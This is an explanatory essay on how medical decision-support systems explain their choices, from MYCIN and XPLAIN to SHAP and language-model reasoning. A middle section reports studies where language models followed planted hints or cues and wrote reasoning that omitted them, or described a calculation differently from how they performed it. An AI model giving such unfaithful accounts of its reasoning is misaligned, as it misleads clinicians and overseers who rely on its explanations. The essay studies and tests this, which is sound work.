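One MYCIN rule prohibits prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight, but it omits the reason. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the drug collects in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without this knowledge, so the knowledge base did not contain it. A supervisor may need it, however. Stained teeth might be acceptable if a child had a life-threatening infection and no other drug would work, but a supervisor could not tell from the rule that this is the harm it prevents.

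MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. One rule uses steroid treatment as a clue to which bacteria are causing meningitis, and another uses alcoholism. MYCIN tried such rules in the order people had entered them, so if it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the order had no medical basis. Within a rule, the order of the conditions often did reflect a doctor's strategy, such as establishing meningitis before asking what type it is, but the program had no record of that strategy and so could not report it.

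Some rules also left out the concepts that connect a finding to its conclusion. One went directly from a low white-cell count to three kinds of bacteria. Clancey explains that a low count is a form of weakened immunity, which leaves the patient vulnerable to organisms that normally live in the body, including these three. He wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by tying each to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and lowers the patient's defences.

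A causal explanation can always go deeper, so designers have to decide where to stop, and they have to check that the explanation is true. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, although it still works as a memory aid. Clancey also found that doctors often struggled to justify rules they believed and followed, so an expert may construct a justification only when asked. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) came to see justifications as rationales written after the fact that help people interpret and improve a rule, rather than as objective evidence that the rule is correct.

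### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons for the code

William Swartout tried to prevent the justification from being lost. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the margin between a useful dose and a poisonous one is small. When the original program requested the patient's blood calcium and the doctor typed "why?", it displayed its top goal, which was to begin therapy, then the step of checking sensitivities, and then its current task, checking sensitivity due to calcium.

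In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows wanted a different kind of reason. One of them asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to explain in person that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, observes that programmers use such knowledge to write a program but need not include it in the code, just as a cook can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder does. His system, XPLAIN, therefore wrote the advisor's code itself and kept a record of how it had done so. It drew on two bodies of knowledge:

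- a domain model, which stores causal facts, for example that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis can all lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening heart rhythm;
- domain principles, which are general methods. One of them applies when a finding and a drug can cause the same dangerous change. The program should then check for the finding and reduce the dose if it is present.

XPLAIN divided the goal of administering digitalis into smaller goals, including anticipating poisoning. It searched the domain model for findings that matched the principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each. It also saved the principle and the causal facts that led to each check.

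When a doctor asked the new program why it had asked for the potassium level, it could explain that it would reduce the digitalis dose if potassium was low, because low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to fibrillation. When the next question was about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

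XPLAIN produced both its code and these sentences from the same knowledge. If a programmer had stored the sentences as ready-made text, someone could later have changed the code and forgotten to update them. Making the causes explicit also made the medical knowledge more precise. Swartout left advanced age and thyroid function out of the new list of sensitivities because they tend to slow the body's removal of digitalis instead of making the heart more sensitive to it.

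XPLAIN's causal facts explain why the dose should fall when calcium is high, but the sample explanations do not justify the size of the reduction. The original advisor used a factor of 0.75, and a supervisor who wanted to know why the dose should fall by a quarter would need other evidence.

### Toulmin's parts of an argument

XPLAIN's approach requires designers to build the whole system around its explanations. Designers can instead collect reasons that already exist in sources such as the patient's record, the program's rules and a published guideline. Shankar, Tu and Musen's *Medical Arguments in an Automated Health Care System* describes WOZ, which uses this method to explain the recommendations of ATHENA, a system for treating high blood pressure at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, California. WOZ organises the reasons using the parts of an argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin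 described in 1958. The table applies these parts to a recommendation to add a thiazide diuretic, a common blood pressure drug.

| Part | Role | In this recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | Add a thiazide diuretic |
| Data | Facts about the case | Only the upper blood pressure reading is high; the patient has diabetes and has had a heart attack |
| Warrant | Knowledge that leads from the data to the claim | The blood pressure pattern is a compelling reason for the drug; the other two conditions are weaker reasons |
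| Backing | Support for the warrant | The national guideline and published studies |
| Qualifier | Confidence in the claim | The strength of the recommendation |
| Rebuttal | What would defeat the claim | The program made a wrong assumption about missing data |

Every part of the argument except the claim and the qualifier belongs to its grounds, and separating these parts helps a supervisor locate an error. A faulty blood pressure reading is an error in the data. If the designers misread the guideline, the error is in the warrant, and if the guideline is out of date, the error is in the backing.

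WOZ keeps a template for each type of recommendation and fills it with the patient's details. The explanation opens one level at a time, starting with the patient data and the indications for the drug and ending with the abstract of a study. In a survey of 58 primary care professionals, most wanted to see at least the rules behind a recommendation, and nearly half also wanted the relevant guideline text. In a pilot study with 20 doctors in training, most thought that seeing different levels of detail built confidence in the recommendations, but this does not establish that the explanations helped them recognise bad recommendations.

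The template for drugs has room for only one kind of rebuttal. Thiazides can aggravate gout, for example, and a supervisor would want to see that objection for a patient with gout. The guideline's labels for its indications, "compelling" and "relative", also give only a rough idea of how much each condition counts.

### Weight of evidence

Clancey reports that the numbers on MYCIN's rules about causes generally combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of considering the disease when choosing treatment. A high number could therefore mean strong evidence or a disease too dangerous to miss, whereas the weight of evidence measures only the strength of the evidence.

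To calculate it, the program converts the probability of a disease into odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1:4, because one patient in five has the disease and four do not. Each finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

New odds = old odds × P(finding | disease) / P(finding | no disease)

If the finding occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of patients without the disease, the ratio of these rates is 8. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of this ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the program can add the weights. A positive weight counts for the disease and a negative one counts against it.

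| Item | Effect on odds | Weight (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of 20% | 1:4 | −0.60 |
| First finding | × 8 | +0.90 |
| Second finding | × ½ | −0.30 |
| Result: 50% | 1:1 | 0 |

In their work on dyspepsia (indigestion), David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones presented the evidence for and against a diagnosis as a balance sheet. Findings that favour the diagnosis go in one column and those against it in another. Adding the difference between the columns to the starting score gives a probability. *Taking a calculated risk* (Spiegelhalter, Crean and colleagues, 1987) describes an index they derived with two colleagues, which uses 14 simple questions to assess the chance of an ulcer. Doctors still use simpler scores that they can add up by hand. *Interval Coded Scoring* (2018) gives examples for appendicitis and pneumonia, in which each item earns points and the total corresponds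 to an observed level of risk.

A balance sheet can distinguish between patients who have the same probability of disease. The patient in the table has a 50% chance because of one strong finding for the disease and a weaker one against it. Another patient might have a 50% chance before any tests. A supervisor might want to recheck the first patient's strong finding, but would have nothing to recheck for the second.

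Each weight compares two possibilities, and the report should name them. The table compares having the disease with not having it. In *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, Lacave and Díez describe Pathfinder, the program for lymph-node disease, which drew bars comparing one disease, or group of diseases, with another. Even a very abnormal finding would have a weight of zero if it were equally common in both diseases.

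The same arithmetic applies to Decision2Care's embolism case. If nothing else changed the probability, the abdominal scan, which raised it from 0.05 to 0.45, multiplied the odds by about 16, a weight of 1.2. The chest scan, which raised it to 0.96, multiplied the odds by about 29, a weight of 1.5. These weights show how much each scan changed the model's estimate. To check whether the changes were correct, a supervisor would have to compare the weights with data on how often such scan results occur in patients with and without an embolism.

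Changes in probability are hard to put into words. Lacave and Díez describe a scheme that used "a great deal more likely" when a probability had risen at least fivefold. The phrase would apply to the rise from 0.05 to 0.45 and to a rise from 0.01 to 0.05, but not to the rise from 0.45 to 0.96. A later experiment found that people's choice of words depends more on the difference between the two probabilities than on their ratio.

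### Would a missing result change the choice?

The value of information is how much learning something before making a decision is expected to improve that decision. So a test has value only if at least one possible result would change the choice. MYCIN could justify a question by citing a rule that used the answer, even if no answer would have changed the treatment.

Suppose the patient in the table has a 50% chance of disease, and treatment is worthwhile when that chance is above 30%. Test A detects 55% of cases and clears 91% of healthy patients. Test B detects 92% of cases and clears 80% of healthy patients.

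| Test | Probability if positive | Probability if negative | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 33% | Treat either way |
| B | 82% | 9% | Treat only if positive |

Test A could move the probability by 36 points, but the doctor would treat the patient whatever the result, so it has no value for this decision. Test B has value because a negative result would mean not treating, and the system can report that reason in one sentence.

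In general:

Value = Σ P(result) × EU(best option given the result) − EU(best option now)

If treating a sick patient gains 7 units of utility and treating a healthy one loses 3, the treatment threshold is 30%. For a patient with a 50% chance of being sick, treating now has an expected utility (EU) of 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 2. With Test B, 46 sick and 10 healthy patients out of 100 such patients would be treated, which gives an EU of 0.46 × 7 − 0.10 × 3 = 2.92. The test is therefore worth 0.92 units, before subtracting its own cost, risk and delay.

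This answer depends on the threshold. If treatment were worthwhile only above 40%, a negative result on Test A would change the choice too. The system should therefore report the threshold with its request, so that a supervisor who disagrees with the threshold can reconsider the test. It should also evaluate combinations of tests, because tests that wouldn't change the choice separately can change it together. Two independent tests like A, both negative, would lower the probability to 20%.

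Some programs, such as the training and decision-support tool BANTER, which Lacave and Díez review, can instead select the most informative test for confirming or excluding a diagnosis. But as with Test A, a test can be informative about the diagnosis without affecting the treatment.

Fox and Krause's method can report that a test is relevant before anyone has the result, and it needs no probabilities. But it does not show whether the result is worth the trouble of getting.

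### When findings overlap

Adding weights gives the right answer only if the findings are independent, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. Suppose two findings each multiply the odds by 8, and the starting odds are again 1:4. Adding both weights gives odds of 16:1, or 94%. But if every patient with one finding also has the other, the second adds no information. The correct odds are then 2:1, or 67%, and the balance sheet's layout would not reveal the error.

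One remedy is to calculate each weight in light of the findings already entered. The first finding then gets a weight of 0.90 and the second gets zero. The total is correct, but entering the findings in the opposite order swaps the weights. Lacave and Díez point out this dependence on order in a later "evidence balance sheet" by Madigan and colleagues. A supervisor who saw the zero might conclude that the second finding was medically irrelevant, when it was only redundant given the first.

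Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones instead adjusted their weights using logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates all the weights together and so reduces double counting. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) uses a belief network, also called a Bayesian network, to represent medical knowledge as a graph whose links show which variables depend directly on each other. The program can then calculate exact probabilities without assuming all findings are independent.

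A finding can affect a diagnosis through several paths, which makes the calculation harder to explain. INSITE, another program in Lacave and Díez's review, highlights the paths that agree with the result and shades those that conflict with it. It measures a finding's influence by recalculating the result without that finding. If two findings duplicate each other, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both can appear unimportant unless the program also removes them together.

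### Feature attribution

For neural networks and other models that a supervisor cannot read directly, feature attribution methods give each input a share of the credit for the output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's earnings among its members. For each input, SHAP averages how much the output changes when that input becomes known, across every possible order of revealing the inputs. If two findings are duplicates and the model uses them equally, they split the credit equally.

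The calculation is easy to follow with two findings. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither finding | 20% |
| Fever only | 40% |
| Low blood pressure only | 30% |
| Both | 80% |

Fever adds 20 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 35. Low blood pressure adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 25. Adding both values to the starting 20% gives the prediction of 80%. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million combinations of known and unknown inputs, so software generally uses shortcuts or samples.

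The 35 points are fever's averaged share of the difference between this patient's prediction and the model's average prediction. They are not the effect of fever alone, which raises the risk by 20 points in this example. The values also depend on the comparison group. Fever would usually get less credit when the patient is compared with patients on an infectious disease ward, where fever is common, than with the general population. Many charts use log-odds instead of percentage points, so the units need a label.

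SHAP also needs a way to represent a missing input, since most models require a value for every input. One approach is to substitute values from other patients, but this can create impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man. Another is to substitute only values that fit the patient's known findings, but then an input the model never uses can receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. Two SHAP charts for the same prediction can therefore differ, so the supervisor should know which approach the software used.

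Even a correctly calculated SHAP value is not a medical reason. In a sepsis model, a doctor's order for a blood culture might have a large SHAP value. Doctors order cultures when they suspect an infection, so the order may predict sepsis well without causing it. A supervisor who treated the model's high risk score as independent confirmation of the doctor's suspicion would be counting that suspicion twice.

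SHAP charts now commonly accompany published clinical prediction models. In Toulmin's terms, a SHAP chart shows the data and attaches a number to each item, but it provides no warrant or backing. A designer can add a sentence of medical explanation beside each bar, though this sentence has the same weakness as other ready-made text because it does not come from the model. A guideline may confirm that fever is a sign of sepsis, but the model could have learned to use the temperature reading for some other reason.

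## Are the reasons a system gives the ones that produced its choice?

Suppose a system recommends treating a patient for a blood clot in the lung and gives the chest scan as its reason. The scan does show a clot, and the treatment is correct. But in the system's training data, nearly every patient from one ward had a clot, and the system would recommend the same treatment for anyone from that ward, even with a clear scan. A visible clot is a good reason for treatment, so the explanation is plausible, but it is not faithful because the system based its choice on the ward.

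A supervisor who compares the explanation with the scan will find nothing wrong. But another patient from the same ward who has a clear scan may receive anti-clotting drugs, which can cause dangerous bleeding, and the system may overlook a clot in a patient from a different ward.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for a faithful explanation. Each reason must affect the answer, so a reason is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer the same. The answer must depend on the stated reasons and not on something else. The explanation must also include every important cause, though not every step of the computation. The explanation about the scan meets none of these conditions. Barez and colleagues also look for sound reasoning but don't strictly require it, because a faithful account of a model that reasons badly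 would have to report the bad reasoning.

### When the arguments produce the choice

In the program that Fox and Krause describe, the arguments on the screen are the ones the aggregation rule counts, so the supervisor doesn't have to wonder whether other reasons affected the choice. The wording can still mislead if a PROforma author changes the condition that activates an argument but not its caption.

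*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies the same principle to a system that uses a language model. The system, VERDICT, decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. The language model only translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical conditions. It marks each fact about the patient as observed, assumed under a stated policy, or unknown. A logic solver then derives the decision and finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse it. The explanation given to the supervisor comes from the solver's derivation, although a language model puts it into words.

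A faithful reason can still be wrong, because if the language model misreads the record, the solver will reason correctly from a false fact. In a test on 363 patient-trial pairs, VERDICT's answer differed from the reference answer 59 times. Ten of these differences came from misinterpreted text and 31 from the way the system filled in missing information. The patient records were synthetic, and real ones are usually messier.

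A faithful reason can also rest on wrong medical knowledge. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, gave five language models different combinations of a patient's findings and measured how the preference for each diagnosis changed. In one pattern, the absence of recent travel increased the preference for diagnosing an asthma attack. An explanation that listed "no recent travel" as a reason for that diagnosis would have been faithful but medically worthless. It would still have helped a supervisor, because most clinicians would notice the mistake at once.

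### Explanations fitted to a statistical model

For a neural network or other statistical model, separate software such as SHAP is designed to explain each prediction afterwards. LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in that formula serve as the explanation of the patient's prediction.

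Both methods run the real model, so they can detect influences that a clinician would not expect. If the ward is one of the inputs, they will probably assign it a large share of the credit. But the model may infer the ward indirectly, for example from a mark that a portable scanner leaves on the image, and then no bar on the chart will be labeled as the ward. LIME's formula also only approximates the model, and may do so poorly for an unusual patient.

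Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that a crude shortcut can look like medical reasoning, because neither method shows what the model has learned about an input.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps can contribute to the answer, because the model takes in its own earlier text as it writes. But a model can also reach an answer internally and then write steps that lead to it. Barez and colleagues describe a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

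Medical researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer. Barez and colleagues examined 35 papers on medical AI from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. In 14 of them, a central claim depended on this assumption.

Most experiments plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct answer was always in the same position. On the next question, the models often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now obsolete, and newer ones may be less susceptible. Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tried the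 same method on three commercial models, which chose the misleading position in only 1–2% of cases.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer in prompts to newer models trained to reason at length. They then checked how often the models mentioned a hint when they had used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

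Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where B was wrong. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did.

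The clinical equivalent might be a referral letter that suggests a diagnosis. If the letter influenced the model, the supervisor could read a fluent medical argument for that diagnosis without learning that the diagnosis began as a colleague's guess.

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues required each reasoning step to quote a phrase from the question, then blacked out one quoted phrase at a time and reran the question. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the reasoning was often after-the-fact justification. But exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model that used all of them could still give the same answer without one. The researchers also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. That comparison is weak, because each model had only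 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, editing both the questions and the reasoning. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

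This was typical of the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers had stored. After a change to a patient's age or sex, the severity of a condition, or the presence of a symptom, the new fact appeared in the reasoning only 10.5% of the time. In 72.9% of cases, the change was missing from the reasoning and the answer stayed the same. This omission is worrying even though the unchanged answers were not necessarily mistakes. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and agreed in 98.5% of cases that the edit had not clearly made the original answer wrong.

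The researchers also deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning and let the model continue from there. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in 12 of the 14 models. They tested nine of the models without any written reasoning, and most did about as well or better.

Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not determine the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did determine it, and they claim to have shown only that the reasoning is decorative. Their results may not apply to the best current models or to harder tasks, because most of the 14 models were small and many exam questions need recall more than reasoning. Barez and colleagues note that models depend more on their written steps when a problem is too complex to solve without them.

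VERDICT tested stated reasons on patient records instead of exam questions. It took cases in which a language model had declared a patient ineligible for a trial, rewrote the record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and ran the model again. Depending on the system, the decision changed in only 27–65% of cases. Asking one system to list everything that would have to change for the patient to qualify raised its rate only from 49% to 58%. A clinician judged about 80% of the rewritten records valid, so faulty rewriting probably accounts for some of the unchanged decisions. In others, the explanation may have left out a further reason for the decision.

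Evaluations of general-purpose models in late 2026 found that reading a model's reasoning can still reveal problems but is not reliable enough to be the only check.

### How to test a stated reason

A developer or auditor can change or remove a finding the system cites as a reason, then run the case again. Bao and colleagues can do this routinely because Decision2Care completes a work-up in seconds. If the choice changes, the finding probably mattered, although the edit may have created a case unlike any in the model's training data. If the choice stays the same, either the finding did not matter or the remaining findings were enough to produce the same choice.

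Removing several items together helps to separate these possibilities. Liao and colleagues selected eight findings per patient. Testing each finding alone takes 9 runs, adding pairs brings the total to 37, adding groups of three brings it to 93, and testing every possible combination takes 256. Medical reviewers later judged that 11 of the patterns found by testing groups of up to three were invalid. Testing single findings would have caught none of these 11, and adding pairs only four.

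The auditor should look at the system's probabilities or scores as well as its final choice. In one case, a patient had a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Removing that history sharply reduced one model's preference for the diagnosis but left it in first place. Removing a finding is also different from reversing it. Deleting the entry "no chest pain" leaves it unknown whether the patient has chest pain, but does not indicate that the patient does.

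Inserting an irrelevant cue, such as a different ward, can expose an influence that the explanation omits, but only if the auditor thinks to test that cue. A model that always mentions the inserted cue may still leave out other influences. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that these tests can exaggerate how unfaithful a model is.

Another test is to reword the case without changing its medical facts. If the choice changes, it depended partly on the wording. A stable choice does not show which facts the system used, since a system that used only the patient's ward would also give a stable choice. Rewording also gives the other tests a baseline. The models that Xu and colleagues tested changed their answers only slightly more often after edits to important content than after harmless ones. For such models, one changed answer after a finding is removed is weak evidence that the finding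 mattered.

Another way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to edit that reasoning and see if the answer changes. But the model may follow the edited text simply because somebody supplied it, and the answer would then change even if the model's own reasoning normally had no effect. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) raises this problem for medical models that interpret images.

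A supervisor can catch invented or misquoted findings by checking each cited fact against the record, without rerunning the system, but this check cannot show that a fact influenced the choice. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about checklists for scoring a model's reasoning. A model can give complete and correct reasoning that did not cause its answer, so only a test that changes something can measure faithfulness.

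### Citations, quotations and EviGen

A citation to the medical literature has the same limitation. A guideline might establish that a clot on a chest scan justifies treatment, but it applies to every patient with such a scan. The system in the opening example could cite it correctly while basing its choice on the ward. Bao and colleagues make the same criticism of diagnostic systems that link their reasoning to medical sources, because the links do not show how an individual patient's findings affected the decision.

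The citations a system gives may be incorrect. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which covers rare diseases, reports that 88% of the author-and-year references from an ordinary language model pointed to the wrong papers.

EviGen tries to connect the explanation to the evidence behind the prediction. Li, Burre and colleagues (2026), in *EVIGEN*, designed it for patient records that are too long for a clinician to read in full. It works in three stages:

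- A neural network learns from past patients which kinds of passages predict an outcome. It finds such passages in the new patient's record and calculates a probability. An attribution method then gives each passage a score for how much it raised or lowered the prediction.
- A language model receives the probability and the highest-scoring passages. For each passage, it writes a short reason with an exact quotation and a reference to the original note. Software checks that the quotation really appears there.
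- Another language model flags reasoning steps that look unreliable.

In one example, EviGen gives a child a 0.84 probability of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It quotes one note that the child's brother, father and sister have ADHD, scored +0.36, and another that the child was born at 32 weeks, scored +0.28. A clinician can look up both notes.

Li and colleagues tested whether the selected passages contain the information the prediction needs. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died within a year than to one who survived. The AUC was 0.868 with only the five highest-scoring passages, 0.871 with the full system, and 0.661 with five passages from an ordinary text search. This is good evidence that the selected passages matter across patients as a group, though five may not be enough for every patient.

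The written reasons are less certain to be the ones that produced the choice. The language model adds the medical explanation, such as how premature birth affects brain development, after the network has calculated the probability. Each score also applies to a whole passage, which may contain facts other than the one quoted.

Li and colleagues use "faithful" to mean that the record supports the rationale, not that the rationale caused the prediction. A rationale passed only if all its quotations were accurate and all its reasoning followed from them. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote rationales for the risk of death, 59% passed with EviGen's passages, compared with 14% with passages from a text search and 6% with the full record. EviGen did better than both alternatives in 11 of 12 combinations of language model and task. In EviGen's best result, about a third of the rationales still failed at least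 one check.

In a pilot study, seven medical students gave EviGen's rationales an average rating of 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for ordinary explanations from a language model and 2.71 for the selected passages alone. Six preferred EviGen, though they found the ordinary explanations easier to use. The students could not check the quotations against the records and had to assume that the predictions were correct, so the pilot measured how useful the rationales seemed but did not test whether they helped anyone find a mistake.

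### Should supervisors use explanations that may be unfaithful?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that always matched the opaque model would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong, and the user cannot tell when. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly concluded that current explanation methods were unlikely to support decisions about individual patients, and recommended testing the models thoroughly instead.

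Rudin's advice is easier to follow for a risk score with 14 questions than for a system that must read years of clinical notes. Barez and colleagues report that language models with more readable internal calculations perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size, and would have to be impractically large to perform as well. VERDICT is a compromise in which a language model reads the record and a transparent method makes the decision, but it works only when someone can write the decision as logical conditions.

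The opposing view is that an imperfect explanation can still help. Barez and colleagues, who do not fully share this view, describe a model that diagnoses a patient by matching them to similar cases in its training data, then justifies the diagnosis from textbook knowledge. The justification is unfaithful, but a doctor can still use it to check the diagnosis.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide evidence that many explanations also contain real information about the model. They reasoned that if a model's explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict the model's answers for similar cases. If a model predicts heart disease because of a patient's age, for example, its explanation should help the observer predict what it will answer for a younger patient who is otherwise the same. They measured how much of the possible improvement the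 explanation delivered:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 75% to 80%, it adds 5 of the possible 25 points, a gain of 0.2. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, including heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer, the gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that the model's own explanations contained more than an outsider's reasonable guess.

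But 5–15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The observers were themselves language models, predicting yes-or-no answers about patients described by a short list of features. Clinicians working with real records might learn less from the explanations, or be misled more often.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the supervisor wants to know. A supervisor deciding whether a treatment suits the current patient can check the claims in the explanation. If the system cites a clot that is not on the scan, the supervisor has found an error, whether or not the explanation is faithful. But an explanation written to justify a choice may leave out the evidence against it, so the supervisor also has to look for that evidence independently.

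A supervisor deciding whether to trust the system with the next patient needs to know what its choices depend on. For that purpose, an accurate but unfaithful explanation can be worse than none, because it gives the supervisor no reason to investigate. In the opening example, checking the scan would confirm that the patient needs treatment, but finding the fault would require rerunning the case with a different ward.

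## How does a record of the decision help to find the source of an error?

A reviewer needs a record of the decision to rerun a case with one item changed. The record is most useful after a bad result, when someone has to work out which part of the decision to fix.

In Fox and Krause's story, the program concluded that Fred Smith had no organic disease and prescribed antacids. If he came back a few months later with gastric cancer, at least six things could have gone wrong, and each would need a different repair.

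| Source of the error | How it might have happened to Fred | Where the record would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing data | The endoscopy report in his file belonged to another patient | The inputs as the program received them, with their origin |
| An option never considered | Nobody had included a repeat endoscopy among the options | The list of options |
| Faulty knowledge | A rule treated one clear endoscopy as proof that he had no cancer, although endoscopies sometimes miss one | The arguments and their grounds |
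| Bad aggregation | Several weak arguments outweighed a strong one | The weight of each argument, and the rule that combined them |
| Stopping too early | The program closed the decision before a biopsy result arrived | The times, the list of missing information and the rule for deciding |
| A human misreading | The screen advised a check-up in six weeks, and the doctor took this for an all-clear | What the screen showed, and what the doctor did next |

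A misfiled report and a bad rule could lead the program to the same conclusion, so a reviewer who had only the conclusion could not tell which was the cause. A log of the calculations would not reveal the doctor's misreading, because the calculations were correct. A missing option is also easy to overlook, but the reviewer could guard against this by writing down the reasonable options before opening the program's list.

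When a language model reads the notes and explicit rules make the decision, most faults seem to come from the model's reading. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* describes such a system. In 300 charts, it failed to extract the necessary facts 22 times and got a drug dose wrong 6 times, and few failures came from its logic. VERDICT's errors in matching patients to trials also came mostly from misread text and missing information. In another 28 of the first system's charts, the human reviewers disagreed with each other about the right answer, so it helps to confirm that the system made an error before looking for the source.

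### TEIRESIAS: from a wrong answer to a missing rule

MYCIN's users could type WHY and HOW to see its rules, but they had to find a faulty rule themselves. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that guided the search. It kept a detailed record of what MYCIN did during a consultation. A medical expert could use TEIRESIAS without knowing how to program.

In Davis's example, MYCIN attributes a patient's bloodstream infection to two bacteria, E. coli and Pseudomonas aeruginosa. The expert answers that Pseudomonas is wrong and that two other bacteria, Klebsiella pneumoniae and a kind of Proteus, are missing. TEIRESIAS starts with the one that should not be there and works backwards:

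1. It displays Rule 184, which produced the wrong conclusion. This rule covers rod-shaped, gram-negative organisms that can grow with or without oxygen and whose category is unknown. It treats these facts as weak evidence (0.3) for Pseudomonas. The expert accepts the rule but thinks it should not have applied, because MYCIN should have worked out that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae.
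2. TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that could have put the organism in that category, and marks the condition that stopped each one. The expert finds nothing wrong with either rule and agrees that neither fits this patient.
3. That leaves a missing rule. TEIRESIAS asks the expert for one that would establish the category in this case.

Under the expert's new rule, a bloodstream infection with no known source is strong evidence (0.8) for the Enterobacteriaceae when the sample comes from a normally sterile part of the body. TEIRESIAS compares this rule with the existing rules about categories, most of which also include a condition on where the organism entered the body. It proposes adding the condition that the organism entered through the gut, and the expert agrees.

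TEIRESIAS then reruns the consultation using the answers MYCIN saved the first time, and all three mistakes disappear. Rule 184 no longer applies because the category is now known, and another rule that needed the category adds the two missing bacteria.

Davis argues that experts find it much easier to correct a particular mistake than to state everything they know. UT Austin's *Interaction with Expert* illustrates this with a teaching example in which a program suggested lung cancer for a 17-year-old with a persistent fever. The symptoms fitted, but the expert would never have expected that cancer in someone so young, so the program gained new rules about age.

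TEIRESIAS also prompted the expert to explain each change, and stored the explanation with the author's name, the date and the patient's case. MYCIN's experts had sometimes found old rules that seemed to make little sense, and wondered why anyone had added them.

The demonstration was easy because Davis had created the fault by deleting a working rule. The method also assumes that MYCIN applies and combines its rules properly. An expert who approves every rule but still rejects the conclusion can report this, but TEIRESIAS cannot trace the problem any further, so it offers little help when the fault is in how the rules are combined. Rerunning one consultation also does not show how the new rule will affect MYCIN's conclusions about other patients.

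### Decision2Care: storing a probability for every option

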